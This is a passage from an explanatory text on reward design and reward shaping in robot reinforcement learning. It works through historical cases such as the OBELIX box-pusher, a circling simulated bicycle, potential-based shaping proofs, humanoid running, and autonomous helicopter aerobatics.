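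Freitag and colleagues found that resetting the policy network at the switch lowered the scores substantially, while deleting the stored experience made little difference in the Control Suite tasks. The benefit came from starting the second stage with a policy that could already do the task. Doing nothing is still a local optimum of the full reward, but a finger that already spins the object would lose a large reward by stopping.

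Freitag and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal while holding its speed, driving smoothly and staying near a planned path. Policies trained on all these objectives at once got stuck early, while those trained with the curriculum kept improving. They scaled the extra reward terms to run from −1 to 1 to discourage the robot from crashing immediately, the equivalent of dropping the pole in cart-pole. They left out a collision penalty because in their tests it mostly discouraged exploration.

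The engineer still has to choose the threshold for the switch, and Freitag and colleagues report that this choice greatly affects the result. Some policies that succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second. The researchers tested the method only in simulation, and they cite a study of self-driving trucks by Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024) in which a three-stage curriculum was largely ineffective.

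Engineers can do much the same by hand. When users load a new robot into Gymnasium's walking and swimming tasks, the Farama Foundation recommends starting with an effort weight of 0 and raising it as needed. Some training software has this kind of schedule built in. For example, mujocolab's changelog refers to a ready-made reward curriculum.

### An obstacle, or an object to push

If a solid wall stands between the fingertip and the target, the arm can no longer reach the target by steadily reducing the distance. The reward gradient still points straight at the target, so the arm presses against the wall. If it stops 5 cm from the target and stays there for 50 steps, its total penalty is 2.5. Going around the end of the wall might take 15 steps at an average distance of 10 cm, for a total penalty of 1.5 and none afterwards. The detour is the better policy, but every small step towards it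 increases the distance, so pressing against the wall is a local optimum.

One fix is to measure the distance along a route around the wall. Freitag and colleagues gave their mobile robot a progress reward of this kind, for advancing along a path that a planner had computed around the fixed obstacles. The engineer then needs a map and a planner as well as a reward formula.

When the arm has to push an object to a goal, a reward based on the object's distance from the goal has zero gradient nearly everywhere, because moving the joints doesn't change that distance until the arm touches the object. Gymnasium's Pusher task therefore also penalizes the distance from the fingertip to the object. According to the Farama Foundation, this term has a default weight of 0.5, against 1 for the object's distance to the goal and 0.1 for effort. The extra term leads the arm to the object, but it is just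 as high on the wrong side, where the arm can only push the object away from the goal. To reach the other side, the fingertip may have to back off first, which lowers the reward.

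## Paying for partial progress in the 1990s: mobile robots and a bicycle

In Pusher, the arm earns reward for bringing its fingertip to the object, even before the object moves. A reward that guides learning but isn't the aim of the task is called a *shaping reward*. The idea comes from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for rough versions of a trick and gradually demands better ones. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) list early uses on robots. Gullapalli and Barto trained a robot to press keys on a keyboard in 1992, and Dorigo and Colombetti taught one a predefined animal-like behaviour in 1994.

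Robots in the 1990s needed rewards for partial progress because they learned on real hardware. The box-pushing robot described next trained for 2,000 steps, compared with 2 million for the simulated arms of Freitag and colleagues.

### A robot that pushes boxes

Mahadevan and Connell (1991), in *Automatic Programming of Behavior-based Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, describe OBELIX, a round robot about 30 cm across that they built at IBM. OBELIX had to find empty cartons in a cluttered laboratory and push each one until it jammed against a wall.

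The robot's sensors produced 18 yes-or-no readings, which gave 262,144 possible states. Eight sonar units each reported whether something was 9 to 18 inches away and whether something was 18 to 30 inches away. An infrared detector switched on when an object was right against the front, and the current in the drive motor showed whether the robot was stuck. In each state the robot could go forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees.

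Mahadevan and Connell split the task into three behaviours and wrote a separate reward for each:

| Behaviour | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Find a box | +3 for going forward and having an object in the near range ahead | −1 if nothing is there |
| Push the box | +1 for each forward step in contact with it | −3 for losing contact |
| Get unstuck | +1 for coming free and being able to go forward | −3 for staying stuck |

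Getting unstuck took priority over pushing, which took priority over finding. Each behaviour learned only from its own reward. Pushing stayed in control for five steps after the robot lost contact, because otherwise the behaviour would have switched off as soon as it made a mistake and never learned to correct it.

Every reward term compares a sensor reading with a threshold, so the robot could compute its rewards from its own signals without knowing the box's position. This defined the goal loosely, because the robot got the same reward for finding a wall as for finding a box and could tell which it had found only by pushing.

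OBELIX learned by *Q-learning*, an algorithm that matters again later in this section. A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction β of the way towards what the robot has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The robot took the action with the highest Q-value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. With a quarter of a million states and 2,000 steps, it would rarely see the same state twice, so Mahadevan and Connell tried two ways of applying what it learned in one state to similar states. One judged similarity by counting how many sensor readings differed, with more weight on contact and being stuck. The other grouped states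 into statistical clusters.

They compared both learning methods with a program they wrote by hand and with random actions. The learners were much better than random at finding boxes, but not as good as the handwritten program. The clustering version ended with an average reward of 0.16 per step, 29% of the way from the worst possible score of −1 to the best of +3. This average includes the clumsy early steps, so it understates how well the robot was doing by the end. The learners came close to the handwritten program or beat it across the three behaviours. Random actions did badly except at getting unstuck, because a robot moving randomly against an obstacle soon comes free.

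Mahadevan and Connell then compared the three-part robot with a single learner for the whole task. The single learner received 1 for a step spent pushing a box and 0 otherwise. They had tried this approach first, without success. The measure was the number of steps, out of 2,000, that the robot spent pushing a box:

| Method | One learner, one reward | Three behaviours, three rewards |
|---|---|---|
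| Clustering | 35 | 72 |
| Counting differences | 27 | 65 |

Splitting the task at least doubled the amount of pushing. The gain is hard to credit to the rewards alone, because the three-part robot also started with the designers' rules for when each behaviour should take over. The 72 steps of pushing were still less than 4% of the run. Mahadevan and Connell blame the low figure partly on sonar, which detects boxes poorly.

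### Foraging robots and progress estimators

In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, Mataric (1994) had a group of mobile robots learn together to find scattered objects and carry them home. Unlike OBELIX, each robot moved among others that were also learning, so the same action could turn out well at one moment and badly at the next.

The robots learned which of several ready-made behaviours to use under which conditions, rather than learning motor commands, and this left far fewer combinations to try. Two kinds of shaping guided the choice. The first gave rewards for several subgoals instead of a single reward for the finished job. The second was the *progress estimator*, a function that gives positive or negative reward according to immediate, measurable progress towards one goal. For example, a progress estimator for going home could give +1 when a robot carrying an object gets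 closer to home and −1 when it gets further away.

Mataric argued that progress estimators help a robot learn despite noise. They make the learner less sensitive to occasional errors and discourage thrashing, in which a robot keeps trying something that isn't working. They also reduce the chance that an unsuitable behaviour gets credit because the robot was using it when it reached the goal by luck.

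She tested successive levels of shaping over training periods of a fixed length, and the shaped robots performed better at the end. Because the periods were fixed, the comparison mainly measured how quickly the robots learned, and robots with a plain reward might have caught up given more time. On real robots with limited batteries, though, speed may be what matters.

Rewards for partial progress can add up in ways the designer did not plan. A robot that gets a reward for picking up an object can collect it repeatedly by dropping the object and picking it up again, unless the penalty for dropping it is at least as large. The +1 and −1 in the example above have a subtler version of this problem. A robot that moves towards home in three steps of 10 cm and then backs off 30 cm in one step ends where it started with a net reward of 2.

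### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) faced this problem on a larger scale in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal 1,000 m away. One neural network learned to keep the bicycle upright and another learned to steer it towards the goal.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal "but did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point. They realized that their reward function had encouraged this.

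Suppose a bicycle earns a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and 0 for every metre it moves further away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 50 m, it gets 100 m closer over half of each lap and 100 m further away over the other half, so it earns 100 per lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 m away earns 1,000 once. The circling bicycle earns as much in ten laps, and it can continue indefinitely.

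Circling, though, earns only about 0.32 per metre ridden, against 1 per metre for riding straight. Discounting gives more weight to early rewards, so riding straight is better unless the discount factor is above about 0.9996 per metre. Under many settings, then, circling would not be the best policy even for this faulty reward. A bicycle that has only just learned to balance may still learn to circle, because a gentle, steady turn needs few corrections and brings a positive reward from the first lap. When a robot goes in circles, it therefore matters to the engineer whether circling is the true optimum of a faulty reward or the robot got stuck before learning something better.

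The direct fix is to penalize retreat at the same rate as approach is rewarded, so that each lap adds up to 100 − 100 = 0. Later researchers gave the bicycle a different reward, which fell as it leaned further and as its heading turned away from the goal. A bicycle riding in circles points in every direction equally often, so it earns only the average over all headings, while one riding straight at the goal earns the maximum at every step. But if this reward is positive at each step and the ride ends at the goal, the best policy may be never to arrive, as with the gripper that hovers beside its goal.

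Hao's one-sided progress term probably did no harm because the reward also penalized distance at every step, so going back and forth lost more reward than it gained. Researchers still use bicycles as a test. Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2026) used a curriculum to train a controller to balance a bicycle model and follow a path.

### Rewarding the change in a score

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which shaping rewards can be added to any task without changing the best policy. They traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that don't meet this condition.

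The form is simple. Give every state s a fixed score Φ(s), called its *potential*. For a step from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the robot trains on r + F in place of r. With Φ set to minus the distance to the goal and no discounting, F is the reduction in distance, positive for approach and negative for retreat.

Klassen's slides on the paper give a small example without discounting. Four states lie in a row before a goal. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the last move into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. Going straight from the first state to the goal now gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each trip back and forth adds 1. The learner can repeat this indefinitely, so it gets more total reward by never reaching the goal.

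Discounting can hide the flaw. At a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51, which is less than reaching the goal, but at 0.999 it is worth about 501, which is more. An engineer who raises the discount factor to make a robot give more weight to later rewards could therefore break a reward function that had been working.

The designer can instead use a potential Φ, with values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in the four states and 9 at the goal. Each move forward between the four states still gets an extra 3, but each move back loses 3. The total reward for a trip back and forth is (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

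If the states form a closed ring and naive shaping rewards every clockwise move, the agent can collect reward by going around repeatedly. With a shaping reward of 3 and a penalty of 1 per move, a lap of 12 states gives a net reward of 12 × (3 − 1) = 24. No potential Φ can reproduce this shaping, because Φ would have to rise by 3 at each state, and after a full lap the starting state would need a potential 36 higher than its own. Potential-based shaping therefore stops the bicycle from gaining shaping reward by riding in circles.

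### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ·max Q*(s′, a′) ]

E means the average over the states that might come next. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after that.

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, which changes nothing:

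Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The middle part, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is F. Write Q′ for Q* − Φ, and the equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[ r + F + γ·max Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for a robot that trains on r + F. With a discount factor below 1 it has only one solution, so Q′ gives the best returns in the shaped task:

Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The potential depends only on the state, so in any given state shaping lowers the values of all the actions by the same amount. The best action therefore remains the best, and the gaps between actions stay the same. Klassen notes that the identity holds for any policy, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

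Klassen's four states make it possible to check this by hand:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best return, original reward | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Potential | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Best return with potential | 106 | 104 | 102 | 100 |

In state 2 of the original task, going forward is worth −1 + 99 = 98 and going back is worth −1 + 97 = 96. With the potential, going forward is worth 2 + 102 = 104 and going back is worth −4 + 106 = 102. Going forward is better by 2 both times. The bottom row equals the top row minus the potential plus 9, the potential of the goal. In a task without discounting, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0 to get exactly Q* − Φ, and the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach the final state.

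There is another way to see the result. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because each potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. The route makes no difference. (The reward for a robot hand that turns a block, covered later, likewise sums to a change in distance.)

The potential of the final state matters and is easy to get wrong. Suppose there is no discounting, the potential is how many metres closer the bicycle is to the goal than at the start, and the bicycle falls after getting 20 m closer. If the program just stops there, the bicycle keeps a shaping reward of 20, so a reckless dash that ends in a fall could beat careful riding that covers 10 m. The theorem treats the end of an episode as one state with one potential, however the episode ended. If that potential is 0, the final step subtracts the 20. It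 also subtracts the 1,000 that a bicycle accumulates by riding 1,000 m to the goal, so the incentive to arrive has to come from the task's own reward.

The formula can also use potentials that change over time. *Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes, gives the version that takes each state's potential at the time step when the agent is in that state.

### When other shaping rewards are safe

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping reward that is not the discounted change in a potential may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is the other change that is always safe.

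The rough reason is that if the shaping reward is not a change in potential, two routes between the same states can collect different amounts of it. Someone could then design a task in which the route with less shaping earns slightly more of the original reward, but by less than the difference in shaping, so the shaped learner would take the wrong route. This argument requires the freedom to choose the task. *Inverse RL*, another set of online notes, states explicitly that the result assumes one can arbitrarily pick the transitions, the rules for how actions change the state.

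An engineer has one robot and one task, so a reward that isn't the change in a potential may still be harmless. OBELIX's reward for finding a box is of this kind. A robot that approached a box, turned away, moved off and came back could collect +3 on the approach and lose only 1 on the way out. Mahadevan and Connell don't report such behaviour. The priority rules may have prevented it, since pushing took over as soon as the robot touched the box, and 2,000 steps left little time to discover it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

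Many of the terms in the standard recipe are not potential-based and don't need to be. An action penalty depends on the action itself, so it can change the best policy, as it does in Reacher when its weight is a hundred times too high. But an engineer who adds the penalty to make a robot move gently wants the best policy to change. The theorem is for terms that the engineer would be willing to remove once the robot has learned the task.

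As Lu and colleagues state it, the guarantee also covers only a single learner, whereas each of Mataric's foraging robots was surrounded by other robots whose behaviour kept changing.

### Where a good potential comes from

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. If a designer sets Φ to minus the distance from the wrong end of the room, the best policy stays the same, but the robot will take longer to find it.

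The ideal potential is the *value function*, V*(s), which gives the best return available from each state. With Φ = V*, the shaped value of every state is zero. The best action has an average shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative average, so the robot could pick the right action from the immediate reward alone.

The trouble is that anyone who knew V* would already have solved the task. The designer has to guess it. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the learner starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Each move costs 1, and a move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress, and a reasonable guess at the value is

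Φ₀(s) = −(number of squares to the goal) / 0.8

On a 10 × 10 grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal and its potential is −22.5. Away from the edges, trying to move towards the goal changes the potential by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 on average, which cancels the −1 reward for the move. Trying to move away gives an average total of −2, so the learner can distinguish good moves from bad ones almost immediately. The experiments also tested half of this potential, a deliberately poor guess.

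In a second test, the learner had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t fixed at 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. This turns a list of subgoals, like the ones Mataric used for foraging, into a potential. The learner receives the 8 for a flag when its count goes up and would lose it if the count ever went down.

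Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this kind of shaping does little beyond supplying the guess. He compared two Q-learners that start with the same table of Q-values, except that one has Φ(s) added to its values in each state s and the other receives the shaping reward F instead. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections at every step.

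One step from Klassen's example shows why. A learner moves from state 2 to state 3, with potentials 3 and 6, at a cost of 1. The learner with shaping starts from a table of zeros, and its error is

(−1 + 3) + 0 − 0 = 2

The learner without shaping starts from a table filled with the potentials, and its error is

−1 + 6 − 3 = 2

Both learners add the same fraction of 2 to their estimates, and the same argument applies at each later step, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing Q-values makes both learners behave the same way. Nearly all the usual rules choose this way, including the one OBELIX used.

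So if a learner keeps a table of values, the designer can skip the shaping reward and write the potential into the table at the start. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat did something very similar in their pendulum task, where learning was fastest when the starting values were higher near the top. Wiewiora thought shaping might still be useful with continuous states, where there is no table to fill in.

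The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that in a goal-reaching task, starting estimates that are too low can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If actions have predictable effects, estimates that are too high keep the growth polynomial, because each action turns out worse than estimated and the learner moves on to others. Minus the straight-line distance to the goal is therefore a poor potential for an arm behind a wall. The best policy is still to go around, but the arm starts with high estimates for the place where it is pressed against the wall, and it has to unlearn them.

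In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to free the designer from having to find a potential. Their method converts any extra reward the designer chooses into a potential that the program updates during learning. They claim the same guarantee for this method.

### A running humanoid, with and without potentials

Studies of potential-based shaping have usually used grids and other small problems such as cart-pole, and have consistently found faster learning. Westenbroek and colleagues (2022) came close to the ideal potential by shaping with a value function for cart-pole that they obtained in simulation. This let them train with a discount factor of 0, so the learner considered only the next reward. When the value function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor.

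Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested the method on a much larger problem, a simulation of the MIT Humanoid learning to run. They fixed the arms and trained a neural network to control the ten leg joints 100 times a second. A baseline reward paid for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for effort, jerky commands and falling. (The usual terms for walking robots come later.)

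Jeon and colleagues added three common shaping terms to this baseline, for keeping the body upright, keeping it 0.6 m above the ground, and keeping the legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. Each term R is highest when the robot is in the desired posture. The direct version gives the robot R at every step, while the potential-based version uses R as the potential and gives the robot the change in R. They tuned the weights of both versions, then trained ten policies with each and ten with the baseline alone. They compared the policies by total baseline reward, which leaves out the shaping terms.

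They had to break the theorem slightly to make the method work. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot whose posture score improves from 0.500 to 0.504 gets

0.99 × 0.504 − 0.500 = −0.001

which is a penalty for improving. The theorem still holds, since the discrepancies cancel over the whole return. But Jeon and colleagues trained on stretches of 24 steps and found that learning became unstable. They left out the discount factor in F, so that the same improvement gives +0.004, and training became much faster and more stable. The change is equivalent to adding a small direct reward to the exact version, because

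Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the last term is one hundredth of the potential at each step. The best policy may change, but the incentive to move towards the desired posture is weak.

All three groups reached similar total rewards within 1,000 rounds of training, about half an hour of computing. The potential-based policies scored slightly higher and learned slightly faster, but the gain was much smaller than in the earlier studies. Their ten runs also varied less, with a final variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline.

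The baseline policies ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this stance gave side-to-side stability early in training, when staying up matters most, and then persisted. Both kinds of shaping got rid of it. Potential-based terms barely change the best policy, so the inward-turned legs were probably only a local optimum of the baseline reward.

The two methods differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one shaping term at a time from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping performed almost as well across the whole range. With direct shaping, larger weights made the robot run worse to hold its posture. The term for staying upright hurt performance most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Direct shaping rewards the robot at every step while it holds the pose. Potential-based rewards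 average out near zero once the robot has settled into its gait, so they influence its learning less and less. When testing each set of weights takes half an hour or several days, a wide range of workable values may matter more to an engineer than faster learning.

The same property is a drawback if the posture is required. The robot trained with direct shaping ran with its body at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the 0.6 m in the formula, while the one trained with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639 m. The height term had helped the second robot learn, but the robot then settled at a height that suited running better. An engineer who needs the body at 0.6 m, for instance to clear a low doorway, has to put the height in the task's own reward.

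## A model helicopter and a ball-in-a-cup arm in the 2000s

Four years after Ng, Harada and Russell proved their theorem about shaping, Ng used it on a real aircraft. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Ng, Kim and colleagues trained a controller for a Yamaha R-50, an unmanned helicopter 3.6 m long.

An autonomous helicopter cost about $70,000, so the researchers trained the controller in a simulator. They recorded a human pilot's flight, fitted a model of the helicopter's motion to 339 seconds of the recording, and checked it against another 140 seconds. Their learning algorithm, PEGASUS, fixed the simulator's random numbers in advance, so every candidate policy was tested under the same disturbances and luck did not affect the comparison between them. Without this step, they could not learn a reasonable controller.

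### A reward for hovering

The helicopter had to stay at a chosen position (x\*, y\*, z\*) with its nose pointing in a chosen direction, ω\*. Fifty times a second, the policy set four controls. Two tilted the main rotor's plane, one changed the main rotor's thrust, and one changed the tail rotor's thrust. The reward at each step was

r = −[α₁(x − x\*)² + α₂(y − y\*)² + α₃(z − z\*)² + α₄(ω − ω\*)² + α₅ẋ² + α₆ẏ² + α₇ż²] − [β₁a₁² + β₂a₂² + β₃a₃² + β₄a₄²]

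where ẋ, ẏ and ż are the velocities and a₁ to a₄ are the controls. This is the quadratic cost of the linear-quadratic regulator with its sign reversed, and it has no goal bonus.

The formula has no term for how far the helicopter leans. This helps because the tail rotor pushes the helicopter sideways, so it has to lean slightly to stay in place. A penalty on leaning would discourage the lean it needs, but without one the learner can find the right angle.

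Ng and colleagues chose the weights to bring all the terms to roughly the same order of magnitude. If typical errors are 1 m in position and 0.1 radian (about 6°) in heading, the squared position error is 100 times the squared heading error, so the heading weight must be 100 times larger to balance them. This rule doesn't account for how much each error matters, but it was good enough for hovering.

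The heading term also had to account for angles wrapping around. If the target heading is 0.01 radian and the helicopter faces 2π − 0.01, the true error is 0.02. Plain subtraction gives about 6.26, so the squared error becomes 39 instead of 0.0004. That reward would favor turning the helicopter almost all the way round to correct an error of about one degree.

If the simulated helicopter reached a state where the model's calculation broke down, the program also declared a crash, ended the flight and gave a reward of −50,000. All the other rewards were negative, so without a large penalty an early crash could give a higher total reward than continuing to fly, as it does for a cart-pole that gets −1 per step. A full simulated flight lasted 35 seconds, or 1,750 steps. Ignoring discounting, crashing at the start would give a higher total only if the ordinary penalties averaged more than about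 29 per step. However, the sudden jump from no crash penalty to −50,000 made the algorithm's gradient estimates less stable.

The policy kept the real helicopter stable on its first flight and hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. An earlier learned controller for the same helicopter had worked only in simulation.

### A reward for following a path

Ng and colleagues next took three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a radio-controlled helicopter competition. In one, the helicopter flies backwards around an upright triangle, with two turns on the spot. In principle, a hovering controller can do this if the program moves the target position slowly along the route, but the helicopter always trails behind a moving target, and the hovering reward penalizes it for that.

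Suppose the helicopter is 1.5 m behind the target and 0.3 m to one side of the route, with both weights equal to 1. The penalty per step is 2.25 for the lag and 0.09 for the sideways error. Cutting the lag to 1.4 m reduces the penalty by 0.29, about three times as much as removing the sideways error altogether. The learner would therefore fly more aggressively to catch up, even though the helicopter would appear to an observer to be following the route almost perfectly.

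They therefore measured the error from the nearest point on the route instead of from the moving target. A helicopter trailing the target by 1.5 m on a straight line then lost no reward for the lag. But it could also hover anywhere on the route without losing position reward, so they added potential-based shaping with a potential that rose along the route, which gave positive reward for forward progress.

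Strictly, the theorem implies that if hovering on the route is as good as flying along it under the original reward, potential-based shaping leaves the two equally good in the long run. The term favours progress only if the flight stops at a fixed time and the helicopter keeps the potential it has reached. The policy also still received the moving target as an input, which pulled the helicopter forward whatever the reward was.

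Separating the reward from the moving target had another benefit. Helicopters respond faster to commands to climb than to commands to move sideways, so the flight path bulged outwards on the sloping edges of the triangle. Ng and colleagues delayed the target's vertical movement slightly and let the algorithm learn the length of the delay. The reward was still based on the true route. The retrained policy flew all three manoeuvres fairly accurately.

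### Flips, rolls and 24 terms

A helicopter doing a flip has to pass through a sequence of positions, speeds and angles, so a single target state can't describe the goal. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) gave a 1.4 m competition helicopter a target state for every tenth of a second and penalized deviations from it. Their reward had 24 features, each with its own weight: the squares of the errors, the controls, the changes in the controls from one step to the next, and the errors accumulated over time. An extension of the linear-quadratic regulator then computed a controller from this reward and a model of the helicopter.

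Several of the features were added to fix problems. Without a penalty on changes in the controls, the controller switched rapidly between high and low values and flew the real helicopter badly. The penalty fixed this for *funnels*, in which the helicopter flies steep sideways circles with its nose or tail towards the centre, but it interfered with flips and rolls, which need some fast changes. To solve this, the researchers first computed the best sequence of controls for a flight without disturbances, then penalized only changes that departed from that plan. The controller could then make planned changes, such as reversing the rotor's thrust, without penalty.

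Penalties on accumulated error compensated for wind and flaws in the model. A steady wind can hold a helicopter slightly off its heading, and a squared penalty on a small error may be too weak to correct it. The accumulated error keeps growing until correcting it becomes worthwhile. Without this heading term, funnels had heading errors of 20° to 40° and the controllers often failed entirely. Penalizing accumulated position error brought no benefit, and a large weight on it often made the helicopter unstable.

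### Apprenticeship learning step by step

No simple rule gives the right weights for 24 terms. Abbeel and colleagues turned to *apprenticeship learning*, which infers the weights from an expert's behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proposed it for tasks such as driving, where people can do the task but struggle to specify how much each consideration should count. The designer still chooses the features. The method assumes that the expert is maximising some weighted sum of them and looks for weights that would explain the behaviour. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

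The algorithm works as follows:

1. Record the expert. For each feature, add up its discounted values over an attempt and average the totals over all attempts.
2. Take any starting policy and compute the same totals for it.
3. Find the weights, within a fixed overall size, that give the expert a higher return than every policy so far by the widest possible margin.
4. If the margin is very small, stop.
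5. Otherwise, train a new policy on the reward with these weights, compute its totals and return to step 3.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the weights to a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner. Each round trains a learner to pass as the expert, so the next classifier must rely on a new difference.

The algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert without finding the expert's real weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's return is the same weighted sum of its feature totals. If the learner's totals nearly match the expert's, their returns nearly match under any weights of the allowed size, including the real ones. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2016), the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features but not with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's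 policy.

A small example shows how this can go wrong in the air. Suppose there are two features, the squared position error and the squared change in the controls. The pilot averages 1.0 and 0.1 per step. The first controller averages 0.5 and 0.9, so it holds position better than the pilot but jerks the controls. If the weights can only penalize the features, the weights that most favour the pilot penalize only control changes. A controller trained on them would hold the controls still and let the helicopter drift away. If this second controller averages 50 and 0, the next round adds a position penalty of about 0.018 for every 1 on control changes. The weights get more sensible with each round, but the controllers along the way could wreck a helicopter.

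Abbeel and colleagues found that the weights produced during the algorithm's iterations were often unsafe to fly. They stopped using the algorithm and instead compared their controller's flight with the pilot's, then manually adjusted the weights of the features that differed most. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated in a way the pilot's flips did not, and they fixed this by increasing the penalty on changes in the controls.

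Abbeel and colleagues reported the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, and the helicopter could repeat them without pausing to recover. In a funnel with a radius of 5 m, it flew 12 circuits with typical errors of 1.5 m in position and 15° in heading. Expert pilots could maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

### A target path from imperfect flights

The flips were reliable, but *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes these early flips and rolls as novice-level and partly blames target paths written by hand. An ideal flip stays in one place, but no helicopter can do that, because when it is on its side, its rotor pushes it sideways and it starts to fall. A reward that penalizes every deviation from an impossible path penalizes errors the helicopter cannot avoid, and the reward's weights then determine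 which errors it makes.

The problem was worse for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter hangs with its tail down and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The researchers tried extensively to write a target path for it but failed.

The researchers instead got the path from the pilot. He flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept about five of the better flights. Averaging the flights moment by moment would not work, because the pilot flew at slightly different speeds and the average might not be physically possible. Their algorithm assumed that every flight was a distorted copy of one intended path. It alternated between lining up the flights in time and estimating the path that best explained them, subject to a model of how the helicopter moves. The researchers could also add general knowledge, such as that a flip should stay near one spot or that a loop should lie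 in a vertical plane.

The reward was still a quadratic penalty on deviation, but the weights now needed much less tuning. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked, probably because the helicopter could actually fly the target path. The tic-toc succeeded on its first flight. During rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 m, half as much as with the earlier method. The new method also used a more accurate model for each part of the manoeuvre, so the path doesn't explain all of the improvement. In a complete airshow, the position error was 3.29 m on the first flight and fell to 1.75 m after the researchers updated the model with data from the helicopter's own flights. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

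The demonstrations also helped with landing after engine failure, when a pilot has to use the energy of the descent to keep the rotor turning. For the hardest part, slowing down just above the ground, the target was the pilot's best attempt, adjusted to end with no forward speed. All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage.

### A ball in a cup

Ball-in-a-cup is a children's toy in which a ball hangs on a string from the bottom of a cup. The player jerks the cup to throw the ball upwards, then catches it in the cup. Kober and colleagues use the toy as the case study in their survey. A seven-jointed robot arm held the cup, and the string was 40 cm long.

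A sparse reward for a catch would give every miss the same score, so the first reward was based on the smallest distance between the ball and the cup during the attempt. The arm learned to hit the cup with the ball from below or from the side, which is easier than a catch and scores nearly as well. The ball starts underneath the cup, so a learner making small improvements reaches the underside first. To do better, it has to send the ball around the cup and above the rim, and most of that route earns no extra reward.

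The corrected reward has one nonzero value per attempt, at the moment t_c when the ball passes the height of the rim on its way down:

r(t_c) = exp(−α(x_c − x_b)² − α(y_c − y_b)²)

Here (x_c, y_c) and (x_b, y_b) are the horizontal positions of the cup and the ball, and α is 100. If the positions are in metres, a ball that comes down in the middle of the cup scores 1, one that is 5 cm off scores 0.78, and one that is 20 cm off scores 0.02. A ball that hits the underside of the cup scores 0.

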